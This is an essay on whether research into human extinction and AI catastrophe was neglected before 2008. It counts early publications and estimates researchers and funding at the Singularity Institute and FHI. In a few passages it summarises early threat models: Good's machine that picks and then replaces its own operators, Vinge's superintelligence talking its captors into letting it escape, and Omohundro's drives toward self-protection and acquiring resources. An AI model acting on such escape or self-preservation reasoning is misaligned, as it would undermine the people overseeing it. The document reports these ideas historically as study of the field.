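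Physicists later asked similar questions about particle accelerators. Some feared that a collision could shift space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Another fear was that a collision could create a tiny black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. The main argument for safety is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, naturally collide at higher energies than any accelerator can reach, and evidently haven't destroyed the Earth. Physicists used this argument in the early 1980s, and again around 2000 for a new collider in the United States.

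Published estimates of the probability that that collider would cause a catastrophe ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone means 60,000 expected deaths. The physicist Adrian Kent published a critique of the estimates in 2004.

Bostrom cited only three papers on accelerator disasters in 2002, so this literature was small in absolute terms. He objected that physicists reviewed experiments case by case and that the reviewers often had a personal stake in the experiments going ahead. He suggested a public watchdog with the power to commission independent reviews.

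### Disease

A count of all research on infectious disease would be enormous, but it would be a poor measure of research on extinction. To cause human extinction, a natural disease would have to reach almost every group of people on Earth and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. Most medical research is about diseases that spread far less widely or kill a much smaller share of the people they infect.

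Some research on disease still bears on extinction. Bostrom argued that measures against ordinary epidemics, such as monitoring, quarantine and drug stockpiles, would also help against the worst ones. But by that reasoning, almost any improvement in public health is work on existential risk. Bostrom himself wrote only two short paragraphs on natural disease, with no references.

Research on engineered disease is harder to classify. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mice with a contraceptive virus accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Bostrom cited their paper as a warning that somebody might alter human smallpox in the same way. The researchers described their work as virology, and the paper's title was about gene expression and immune responses in mice, so no sensible search for papers on human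 extinction would find it. Nobody could have known before the experiment that it belonged in the count.

### Whether hazard research ignores extinction

The accelerator reviews, and Ehrlich and Sagan, addressed whether a hazard could end humanity, so their work belongs in the counts. Defenders of the neglect claim have a better case for leaving out the disease research and the two 2007 papers on regional nuclear war, which largely did not address that question.

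Whether nuclear winter and asteroid researchers ignored extinction depends on what "ignoring" means. Few of them wrote about it, but anyone who wants to estimate its probability needs their results. For example, nobody can judge whether people would survive a nuclear war without knowing how cold it would get and for how long. A philosopher who considers that question without a climate model is mostly guessing, so excluding the model because its makers did not mention extinction would leave out the better evidence.

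This test can also include too much. Diplomacy affects the chance of nuclear war, so a history of arms control treaties or a study of Soviet politics could help somebody estimate the risk of extinction. If all of that counts, the neglect claim is certainly false, but only because the subject now includes much of political science. A reasonable middle position would include work on how bad the worst outcome could be, or how likely a disaster of that size is, and exclude work that only helps with smaller disasters.

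Under that rule, there was a real body of research before 2008, but much of it covered the early steps on the way to extinction. In their abstract, Ehrlich and colleagues wrote only that they could not exclude the possibility that everyone would die. Going further would have meant asking which groups of people might survive, what they would eat and whether they could recover. A few scholars did address extinction directly. The 2024 list includes Brian Martin's 1982 article *Critique of Nuclear Extinction*, so people were arguing about the idea before the first nuclear winter calculations. But the agencies that paid for the climate models spent almost nothing on the questions about survivors, so the claim of neglect is much stronger for this last step than for the hazards themselves.

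A mention of extinction also does not prove that it motivated the work. In another note to his 2013 paper, Bostrom pointed out that many Cold War peace activists worried openly about human extinction. He suspected that they might have worried just as much if they had been certain that some people would survive.

### The historians' longer record

Historians have shown that people thought about human extinction long before 2002. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) is a history of how people came to realise that humanity could die out, and Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) follows the idea from antiquity to the present.

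Timelines Wiki, which draws partly on Moynihan, lists many of the early examples. In 1826 Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel about a plague that kills almost everyone. In 1844 the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky wrote a story in which an overcrowded humanity decides to blow up the planet, which Moynihan considers the first speculation about deliberate extinction. H. G. Wells published the essay *The Extinction of Man* in 1893. By 1907 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick had called human extinction the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view.

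After 1945 more of the writers were scientists. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned that somebody could build a hydrogen bomb that produced enough fallout to kill everyone on Earth. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and a group of prominent scientists, including Albert Einstein, declared that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1961 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner suggested that 60 percent of civilizations destroy themselves in war, as part of an argument about the chances of detecting signals from other planets.

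These examples contradict Bostrom's 2006 description of four works as nearly the whole effort, but not his milder 2003 claim that there had been little "systematic study". Most of the early examples are stories, essays, letters and public statements. Von Hoerner's article is closer to research, but his figure was a guess. There could be a long list of such works, spread over more than a century, and still hardly any sustained research.

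The history also helps to explain why research started late. Until about 1800 most scientists did not accept that any species could die out. Jehn and colleagues, citing Moynihan, write that people had to realise that human extinction was possible before they could develop concepts such as existential risk. Bostrom added that before 1945 there were arguably no significant natural or man-made existential risks that people could influence, so there may have been little need for such research. These reasons account for the lack of research in the nineteenth century better than in the 1990s, when scholars had read about nuclear winter in *Science* but there were still almost no general studies of human survival.

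## Papers on AI catastrophe written before 2008

Before 2008, the literature on the danger from advanced AI was much thinner than the literature on nuclear winter, which had government funding and dozens of studies well before then. Nobody seems to have published a full count of works on AI catastrophe, but the reference list of a 2015 survey contains 19 from before 2008 that are mainly about it and 28 more that discuss it in part. Only seven of these 47 appeared in academic journals.

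### Published counts

Most counts of AI safety papers start long after 2008. The chart in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, begins in 2016. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers three machine-learning conferences from 2019, and the figures in *Whose Safety?* (2026) begin in 2020. People who count these papers mostly want to know how fast the field is growing now. *Whose Safety?* reports 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025.

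CSER's bibliography goes back further, but it doesn't give the number of AI papers before 2008 either. Volunteers marked which publications were relevant to AI, but Shackelford and colleagues charted only the total for all years together. Their yearly figures, which start in 1978, combine every kind of risk, so they don't show how many of the roughly 86 relevant publications in 2007 were about AI.

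*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) includes only one publication from before 2008. It analysed 608 publications found by searching Scopus titles, abstracts and keywords for "AI safety" or "safe AI". The earliest is from 1995 and the next is from 2011. This search would miss work that used other terms, just as a search for "existential risk" would miss work written before Bostrom introduced that term. None of the 19 works mainly about AI catastrophe has "AI safety" or "safe AI" in its title.

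A search for "AI safety" misses much of the early literature on AI catastrophe, and most of the recent papers it finds are about other subjects. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, and its yearly chart starts in 2015. The largest group of papers is about noise and outliers in data. The smallest is about undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and it includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

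In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), McLean, Read and colleagues reviewed research on a subject closer to AI catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. They searched three databases in August 2020, found 97 different articles and accepted 11. They then found five more in the bibliographies of those 11. At least nine of the 16 date from 2012 or later, so at most seven are from before 2008.

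McLean and colleagues screened the articles they counted, but their criteria were very strict. They accepted only articles in peer-reviewed journals and excluded books, conference papers and reviews. Their search terms included "artificial general intelligence" and "technological singularity", which few people used before the 1990s. Even for their narrow purpose, the database search missed five of the 16 articles.

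Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) covers the early period, from 1863 to 1993, best. It records when someone first made each argument about AI as a possible catastrophe, and leaves out works that only discussed whether AI was possible or when it would arrive. Four of the 13 dated entries rest mainly on a play, a novel or a novelette. Because the timeline omits papers that only repeated earlier arguments, it shows how old the ideas are but gives little evidence of how many people were working on them.

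### Sorting a later survey's references

No count of papers on AI catastrophe written before 2008 has been published, so the next best evidence is a long reference list compiled by people who knew the subject. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviews proposals for dealing with the danger, from outlawing AGI to building machines that learn human values. Of the 314 entries in its reference list, 146 are dated 2007 or earlier, 162 are dated later and six have no date.

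Many of the 146 works have nothing to do with AI catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cited research on psychopathy, computer worms and the effect of thin models on people's body image to support smaller points. The first group below contains works that are mainly about whether advanced AI might harm humanity on a global scale, or about how to prevent that. The second contains works that discuss the danger alongside other topics.

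| Works dated 2007 or earlier | Number | In journals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about AI catastrophe | 19 | 2 |
| Partly about AI catastrophe | 28 | 5 |
| Machine ethics | 25 | 16 |
| Software safety | 4 | 0 |
| Background | 70 | |
| Total | 146 | |

The total is 19 works under the narrow rule and 47 under the wide rule. About 11 percent of the narrow total and 15 percent of the wide total appeared in academic journals. The peer-reviewed shares may be lower, because some of the older journal articles may not have been peer reviewed.

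This sorting relies heavily on titles and on how Sotala and Yampolskiy used each work, and some works could reasonably be classified differently. For example, the robotics researcher Kevin Warwick's 1998 book *In the Mind of the Machine* is in the second group but could be in the first. Moving five or six such works would change the narrow total a good deal without affecting the wide one.

One rough check is a footnote in which Sotala and Yampolskiy cite 18 works whose authors argue that AGI might be a catastrophic or existential risk. Eleven of these are from 2007 or earlier, and all 11 are among the 47. Four of the 11 are in the narrow group: a newspaper piece by Samuel Butler from 1863, Norbert Wiener's 1960 article, a 1993 conference paper by Vernor Vinge, and Hugo de Garis's 2005 book *The Artilect War*. The other works in the narrow group are mostly proposals for making AI safe, so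 their authors took the danger for granted or argued for it only briefly.

Most of the literature was also recent. Of the 47 works, 28 date from 2000 to 2007, an average of three or four a year, and only one is from the 1970s. Three people, Ben Goertzel, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote eight of the 19 works in the narrow group.

### The main early works

The mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in 1960. He warned that machines can act too fast for people to correct them, so people should make sure they give a machine the purpose they really want. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* quotes Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2016 that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that "we still have not solved it".

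The British statistician I. J. Good had made a related argument in 1959. He argued that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good thought this could end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". He developed the idea in a long 1965 chapter in the series *Advances in Computers*, where he called the process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last thing people needed to invent, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The chapter is in the "partly" group because Good spent most of it on how to build the machine.

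Good returned to the danger in 1970, in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. In reply to people who had suggested switching off a machine that tried to take over, he argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He wanted somebody to start an association to study the subject, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. No such thorough discussion appeared in print by then. His article is the only work from the 1970s among the 47, and Muehlhauser's timeline adds only a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz and a novel.

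Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the intelligence explosion to a much wider audience with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a 1993 NASA conference. He argued that people could not keep a superintelligence confined, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Sooner or later, the prisoner would give the captors helpful advice that also led to the prisoner's escape.

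Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, presented in 1994 at the US national conference on AI, is about software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. An agent told to free up disk space might delete files that the user cannot replace. Weld and Etzioni worked out how an agent could plan its actions while avoiding this kind of harm. The paper is an early technical treatment of a machine that does what it was told instead of what the user wanted, but the harm is a lost file, so it belongs under software safety rather than AI catastrophe.

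Of Bostrom's papers from 1998 to 2003, only *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), six pages in a conference volume, is mainly about AI catastrophe. It contains his best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips and which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paper clip factories. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, is about when superintelligence might arrive, so it counts as background. His 2002 paper on existential risks discusses AI as one danger among many.

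Yudkowsky published his early work online through the Singularity Institute. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is a long report on how to design a machine that would stay benevolent while improving itself. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that such a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. His chapter in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* presented his arguments to an academic audience. He wrote that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, because they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

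Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, explained why a machine with harmless goals might still be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and a machine that no longer exists cannot pursue its goal. A sufficiently rational machine would therefore tend to acquire resources and protect itself, even if nobody had designed it to. Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, in a volume of papers on AGI, after putting a first version online in 2007. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite three other papers from the same volume.

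The cut-off at the end of 2007 excludes two of the most influential works, although both authors had written about the subject earlier. Sotala and Yampolskiy list Yudkowsky's chapter under 2011, so a count based on their dates would not include it in 2008.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes most thinking before 2000 about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, as extremely speculative. That description is fair, because Wiener, Good and Vinge offered arguments and thought experiments and had no advanced AI to experiment on. The same is largely true of the work from 2000 to 2007. Nobody could have modelled an AI catastrophe the way climate scientists modelled nuclear winter.

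### What the survey left out

Sotala and Yampolskiy listed works they knew and found useful, so their list can't be complete. They were reviewing proposals, so they had little reason to cite an author who described the danger without suggesting what to do about it. They also knew one circle of writers especially well. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded under an earlier name. They thanked Goertzel, Hibbard, Omohundro, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, among others, for comments. These five and Yudkowsky wrote 11 of the 19 works in the narrow group.

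The two timelines can be used to estimate how many works Sotala and Yampolskiy missed. Apart from fiction, machine ethics and works that do not mention the danger, the timelines list 23 different works from before 2008. Sotala and Yampolskiy list 16 of these, or about 70 percent. The seven they omit are Good's articles of 1959 and 1962, Lukasiewicz's article, an afterword that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote for a story by Vinge, and books by Pamela McCorduck, Ray Kurzweil and Hibbard.

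Dividing by this recall raises the narrow total from 19 to about 27 and the wide total from 47 to about 68. Recall was estimated from only 23 test works, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.84, so the wide total could be from about 55 to 95.

Even 95 may be too low, because the three lists are not independent. Muehlhauser gave Sotala and Yampolskiy "extensive assistance" with their survey, and *Timeline of AI safety* takes several entries from his timeline. If a sociologist or engineer warned about intelligent machines in an obscure journal in 1975, this community could easily have missed the paper, and it would then be missing from all three lists. The lists are much less likely to have missed hundreds of works mainly about AI catastrophe. Muehlhauser had research assistants look for early arguments, and he reported finding no good idea in the old literature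 that he had not already met elsewhere.

The list also allows a rough comparison with research on the dung fly. By the end of 2001, shortly before Bostrom's remark appeared in print, eight of the 19 works mainly about AI catastrophe existed, and 26 of the 47 in the wider group. The 2020 review of dung fly research covers only part of that subject but cites 30 titles from the same years. So there had probably been more scholarly work on the dung fly than on AI catastrophe, and the difference is large if only the works mainly about AI catastrophe are counted. Bostrom never made this comparison, but it fits his remark better than comparing the dung fly with all extinction research, which includes the work on nuclear war.

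Nuclear winter is a more serious comparison. The two reading lists on it contain about 60 works up to 1993. Sotala and Yampolskiy's list contains 14 works up to then that at least partly discuss AI catastrophe, three of them by Good.

### How the total changes with the rules

The count depends on which kinds of publication it includes. Each row of this table adds another kind to those above it.

| Kinds of work included | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
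|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, conference papers and chapters in edited volumes | 4 | 14 |
| Also newspapers, magazines, newsletters and talks | 7 | 19 |
| Also books | 8 | 30 |
| Also web essays and online reports | 19 | 47 |
| Also software safety | 23 | 51 |
| Also machine ethics | 48 | 76 |

The four works in the first row are Wiener's article, Vinge's and Bostrom's conference papers, and Lee McCauley's *AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics* (2007), an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*. Scopus is unlikely to contain many more. Hibbard's first piece on superintelligent machines (2001) was a column in a computer graphics society's newsletter, and Peter Turney's *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991) appeared in the magazine *Canadian Artificial Intelligence*.

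Including books adds 11 works to the wide total but hardly changes the narrow one. Most people met the idea through these books. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but that humanity has little choice but to build them, because only a more capable civilization could survive dangers such as asteroids and deadly viruses. Richard Posner discussed AI at some length in *Catastrophe* (2004). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later remarked that he seemed to have reached his views independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which suggests that the subject was not entirely confined to one circle. Other books in the group are mostly about something else. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is very optimistic about machines smarter than people.

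Web essays and online reports make up 11 of the 19 works in the narrow total. They include Yudkowsky's reports and Omohundro's first paper, so a count meant to show whether anyone was thinking about the problem should include them. At least two of the others seem to have started as conference talks. But if web essays count, it is hard to decide what else should. Subscribers to the extropians mailing list, which started in 1991 and was popular with enthusiasts for future technology, proposed ideas in hundreds of discussions that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed. Yudkowsky also posted on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which began in November 2006. Counting every post as a work would make the total far higher, but it would then measure conversation rather than research.

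Machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that make acceptable moral choices, makes the largest difference. Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term in *AI Magazine* in 1987, when he argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it. The field took shape at a 2005 symposium of the main American AI society. Machine ethics was much more academic than the literature on AI catastrophe. Of its 25 works in the list, 16 appeared in journals or refereed magazines, including six in one 2006 volume of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*.

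There is a good case for including some of this work. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that AGI would be more autonomous than existing systems, and so would need even more reliable ways of making moral choices. They discuss several proposals from machine ethics as possible ways to make AGI safe. If one of these had worked, it would have reduced the risk of catastrophe even if its inventors had not intended that.

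But most of the 25 works are about machines that could do only limited harm. One describes a program that gives advice on medical ethics, and others describe software that compares moral dilemmas with earlier cases. These works are closer to research on ordinary diseases than to research on a pandemic that could kill everyone. If only work on the worst outcomes counts, as with other hazards, most machine ethics from before 2008 does not belong in the total. McCauley's article is a borderline case because he asked whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots could prevent a disaster. If it counted as machine ethics, Wiener's would be the only journal article left in the narrow group.

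The figure for software safety is misleading for a different reason. It adds only four works because Sotala and Yampolskiy cited only four, although engineers had been publishing on the subject for decades. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety grew out of this work and work on the safety of aircraft and medicines, and that methods for proving an AI system safe have roots in methods for checking ordinary software and hardware. Someone who accepts this history could add a very large number of papers, and AI safety in the broad sense would then not look new or tiny. But very few of those engineers asked what would happen if the software were more intelligent than the people checking it.

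## Researchers and money devoted to AI catastrophe before 2008

The literature grew by three or four works a year from 2000 to 2007, so few people were needed to write it. In 2007, the equivalent of two to eight people probably worked full-time on studying AI catastrophe, at a cost of several hundred thousand dollars. Later counts of the field include only two organisations from that period: the Singularity Institute, which began in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened in 2005.

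### The Singularity Institute's people and money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins set up the institute in July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky (2001) announced in April 2001 that it had become a tax-exempt charity and was now accepting donations.

The best published guide to the institute's early finances is *SIAI* (the institute's initials) by Brandon Reinhart (2011), an outsider who was deciding whether to donate. It examines the institute's US tax filings for 2002 to 2009. Reinhart ended up in favour of donating, but most of his figures come straight from the filings. He had no data for 2000 or 2001, though those figures should still exist, because MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a filing for every year from 2000. Public databases of tax filings may not go back that far. ProPublica's *Machine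 Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, for example, starts in 2010.

Tyler Emerson, the institute's new executive director, thanked the donors for March and April 2004 by name in its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). One gave $7,000, another gave $1,200, two gave $200 each, and five gave between $10 and $150 a month. That comes to about $9,000, three-quarters of it from one person. Emerson was also trying to raise up to $20,000 for a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky.

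| Date | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | Three founders; from July 2001, a project to write a programming language for AI | Donations from April 2001 |
| 2002–2003 | Yudkowsky, on research grants; a volunteer coordinator | Income above spending in 2002 and 2003 |
| 2004 | Yudkowsky, an executive director and an advocacy director | $9,000 in donations in March and April; $32,450 in hand in December |
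| 2005 | A second researcher, Michael Wilson, by November | About $72,000 spent on programmes; $95,105 in hand at the end of the year |
| 2006 | Key staff on salaries instead of grants | Up to $100,000 in donations, plus the same again in matching funds |
| 2007 | A director of research from September | $323,000 from three donors; $101,577 spent on a conference |
| January 2008 | Nine people on a draft team list | $568,842 in hand; a draft budget of $391,000 |

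The balance for the end of 2005 is uncertain. The filing for that year implies $165,284, but the next year's filing starts with $95,105. Reinhart noticed that the gap was close to the $72,000 spent on programmes, and concluded that the institute had probably left most of this spending out of one part of the form. The 2008 figures come from an early draft of a planning document, and the budget was presumably for the coming year.

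The institute's income grew quickly from 2006, mostly because of a few rich donors. The investor Peter Thiel led the matching campaign, which ran from December 2005 to February 2006. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as key funders of the field between 2000 and 2012, but the institute's first fundraiser to list Tallinn as a backer was in December 2010. The institute therefore depended heavily on Thiel and two or three others around 2007.

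The institute's income overstates how much work it paid for in these years, because it saved much of the money. If the balances are right, it took in about $474,000 more than it spent in 2006 and 2007 together.

### How much of this was research on the danger

The institute set out to build AI as well as to study its risks. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that its long-term purpose was to build a "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve itself. Until 2006 it gave its purpose in tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its abandoned programming language was also a tool for building AI.

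By 2004, according to Emerson, the institute had decided not to begin any project that might threaten humanity until somebody had proved that the net result would be good. Yudkowsky was working on the theory meant to supply this proof, which was research on AI catastrophe. But Emerson also reported that the design for the AI was close to completion and that the development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. A count of safety researchers that includes both members therefore includes people who hoped to build the dangerous AI.

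This problem grew in September 2007, when Ben Goertzel became director of research. His main project at the institute was OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build general AI. The draft plan of January 2008 listed OpenCog and research fellowships as the institute's two core research projects and set aside $188,000 for research, without dividing the money between them. Goertzel also rejected some of the institute's central claims about the danger. In 2010 he published the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

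Of the nine people on the draft team list, only Goertzel, Yudkowsky and David Hart, the director of open source projects, had titles that suggest research or technical work. The others worked in areas such as outreach, partnerships, strategy and administration. The institute's $391,000 budget could hardly have covered nine full-time salaries and its other costs, so several of the nine were probably part-time or unpaid.

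Even Yudkowsky did not spend all his time on AI. He also wrote a long series of essays on how to reason well, beginning on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He thought the essays would help people think about AI, but most were not about AI catastrophe.

The $101,577 that the institute spent on its annual Singularity Summit in 2007 is also hard to classify. The conference introduced many people to the subject, but its speakers covered all sorts of future technology. Most of the money should therefore be left out of an estimate of research spending, although all of it counts as public outreach.

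### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI is harder to assess because none of the later datasets gives its staff or income for its first years. Oxford may well still have the figures, but until somebody publishes them, any estimate for 2007 depends on an assumption about FHI's size.

Probably only a small share of FHI's work concerned AI. Bostrom, its director, co-edited a 2008 volume in which only one of the 22 chapters was about AI. If that book is a fair guide to FHI's interests, about 5 percent of the institute's work was on AI. The true share could easily have been several times higher, since Bostrom considered AI one of the gravest threats.

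By 2014 the share was much larger. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar describes AI safety research in 2014 as split roughly evenly between FHI and MIRI. But Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of advanced AI, in 2014, so that year is a bad guide to what FHI was doing seven years earlier.

### Estimates that begin later

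Farquhar estimated how much the AI safety field spent each year from 2014. He added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Some described themselves that way, and people in the field told him about others. If an organisation also worked on other subjects, he estimated what share of its projects concerned AI safety. He tried to count money in the year an organisation spent it, not the year a donor promised it.

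He found that the two institutes spent $1.75 million between them in 2014 and did nearly all the work. Total spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

These figures are little help in estimating spending in 2007. Spending nearly doubled each year from 2014 to 2016. If it had also doubled every year from 2007 to 2014, the 2007 total would have been only about $14,000, but Thiel alone gave the Singularity Institute nine times that much that year. If spending had not grown between 2007 and 2014, it would have been $1.75 million in 2007, which is almost certainly too high.

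Farquhar's method would also be hard to apply to earlier years. In 2017, he could ask people which organisations worked on AI safety and read those organisations' descriptions of their current projects. Someone using the method for 2007 would have to rely on people's memories and might miss any group that had closed.

Projecting staff numbers backwards causes even bigger errors. The field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, according to a count from September 2025. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The person who made the count used search engines and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff from their websites. The tables list each organisation's founding year and one staff figure, and the graphs start in 2010.

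Only two organisations in the tables were founded before 2010, the Singularity Institute and FHI, and each is listed with 10 staff. Extending the graphs back to 2005 would therefore give 20 researchers, regardless of how many people the two organisations actually employed that year.

Ten is clearly too high for the Singularity Institute's early years. It had two confirmed members of its development team in 2004. When the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed its staff in February 2011, it had four full-time employees: its president, its chief operating officer, Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon (GiveWell 2011). Three more people received $1,500 a month and free room and board through a fellowship programme. Ten is more plausible for the late 2010s. AI Impacts reports that the institute had seven research fellows at the end of 2016.

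The same problem affects the years the graphs do cover. The table lists Google DeepMind with 30 technical safety staff and a founding date of 2010. If the graphs add up the table's staff numbers by founding date, they count all 30 from 2010. Farquhar thought DeepMind had only three or four at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived.

Working backwards from the field's growth rate doesn't solve the problem. The person who made the 2025 count found that technical staff grew by about 21 percent a year. Projecting the 620 people in the 2025 technical table back 18 years at that rate gives 20 people in 2007, the same number as before. The match is largely luck, and it doesn't confirm the estimate because the growth rate comes from the same table. A 2022 version of the model predicted 484 people for 2025, which was 22 percent too low after only three years.

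A 2026 dataset of events in AI safety has even less information about the early period. It contains 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, but its timeline lists only five from 2005 to 2012, and all five are the founding of an organisation. It dates the Singularity Institute to 2005 instead of 2000, perhaps because the timeline starts in 2005. It shows almost no funding in the early years, although three people gave the institute $323,000 in 2007.

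The dataset's compiler warns that the number of events in a period mostly reflects how thoroughly the data was collected, and that recent years received far more attention. A comparison with Timelines Wiki confirms this. Its page on the Singularity Institute has 18 entries for 2005 to 2007 alone, including conferences, publications and new staff, because its writer was focused on the history of that one organisation and so found more events.

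The same page lists the number of Google Scholar results for "Machine Intelligence Research Institute". There are only four for 2000 to 2007, because the institute did not yet have that name.

### People outside the two institutes

One reader objected that the 2025 count measured people at AI safety organisations, not people working on AI safety. The reader did technical safety research at a university and knew of many others whose employers did not describe themselves as AI safety organisations. The person who made the count agreed. Another reader pointed out that the table overcounted his research centre, listing 25 people there when perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

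Nobody knows how large the missing group is. One estimate from around 2023 put the value of academic work on AI safety at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The lower figure covers only academics connected with effective altruism, while the higher one also includes other academics.

Correcting for this objection adds far fewer people to the pre-2008 count than to today's. Many of today's uncounted researchers study the behaviour of existing AI systems, and there were no comparable systems before 2008. Most of the people outside the two institutes who wrote about AI catastrophe had other jobs. Posner, for example, was a judge.

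The literature gives a rough idea of how much time such people spent on it. At three and a half works a year and two months of full-time work each, the total is about 0.6 full-time equivalents. With a generous allowance for works missing from Sotala and Yampolskiy's list, there might have been seven a year, and at five months each the total would be about three full-time equivalents. Both figures double-count some effort, because people at the two institutes wrote some of these works.

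Three people is far fewer than the number of academics the 2025 count may have missed. But the two institutes were so small in 2007 that three more people could have increased the total by more than half. The objection therefore matters for anyone who wants an exact figure, but correcting for it could not raise the total from a handful of researchers to hundreds.

These figures leave out machine ethics and software safety, as the narrow and wide counts of papers did. The staff counts also leave out volunteers, nine of whom Emerson thanked by name in the spring of 2004. The institute wanted volunteers to design a website, write articles and promote it, which was mostly not research.

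### A range for 2007

The low estimate for the Singularity Institute counts only Yudkowsky and assumes he worked full-time on AI catastrophe. The high estimate adds two more people. For FHI, the low estimate assumes four researchers who spent 5 percent of their time on AI, and the high estimate assumes six who spent 25 percent. The estimates for everyone else are based on the number of publications.

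| | Full-time equivalents | Annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | 1 to 3 | $75,000 to $400,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 0.2 to 1.5 | $20,000 to $150,000 |
| Everyone else | 0.6 to 3 | $60,000 to $300,000 |
| Total | about 2 to 8 | about $150,000 to $850,000 |

The high spending figure for the Singularity Institute is close to its whole draft budget of January 2008. The low figure is based on assumed spending of $250,000 in 2007. It excludes about $100,000 for the conference and half of the rest, counting these as spending on building AI or on general outreach. The other spending figures are based on an assumed cost of $100,000 a year per researcher, including overheads such as office space. For many people in the third row, this is the value of their time, because nobody was paying them specifically to study AI catastrophe.

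FHI's size is the weakest assumption, but an error in it would not change the conclusion much. If FHI had ten researchers who spent half their time on AI, the top of the range would rise from 8 people to about 11, which is still only a little over half of the 20 implied by the 2025 table. Even reaching 11 requires the highest assumption in every row.

The total was probably lower in 2001, when Bostrom first compared research on existential risk with research on the dung fly. FHI did not exist yet, and the Singularity Institute had just begun to accept donations. Even the highest spending estimate for 2007 is about an eighth of what the US government spent on nuclear winter research in 1985, after adjusting for inflation.

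## Whether a small literature means a neglected one

The literature on extinction and AI catastrophe before 2008 was small, but neglect may not be the reason. Physicists publish few papers on perpetual motion machines because they have good reasons to think such machines are impossible, and nobody calls that subject neglected. Four explanations for the small literature are plausible, and each predicts something different about the historical record.

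| Why the literature was small | What the record before 2008 should contain |
|---|---|
| Scholars overlooked the subject | Silence where the subject belongs; capable people who meet the idea late and by chance |
| They considered it and judged the danger remote | Published arguments that the danger is small, and replies to them |
| Nobody could study it with the methods available | Attempts that stalled, then rapid growth once new methods appeared |
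| The work appeared outside journals | Reports, talks, books and web essays, but few journal articles |

A literature may be small because scholars overlooked a serious danger, which would be neglect. They may instead have had good reasons to think the danger remote, in which case it may have received about as much attention as it deserved. If nobody could have studied it, more attention would have achieved little. Some work may also have appeared outside journals, where a journal count would miss it. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the mix can differ from one hazard to another.

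### Bostrom's explanations

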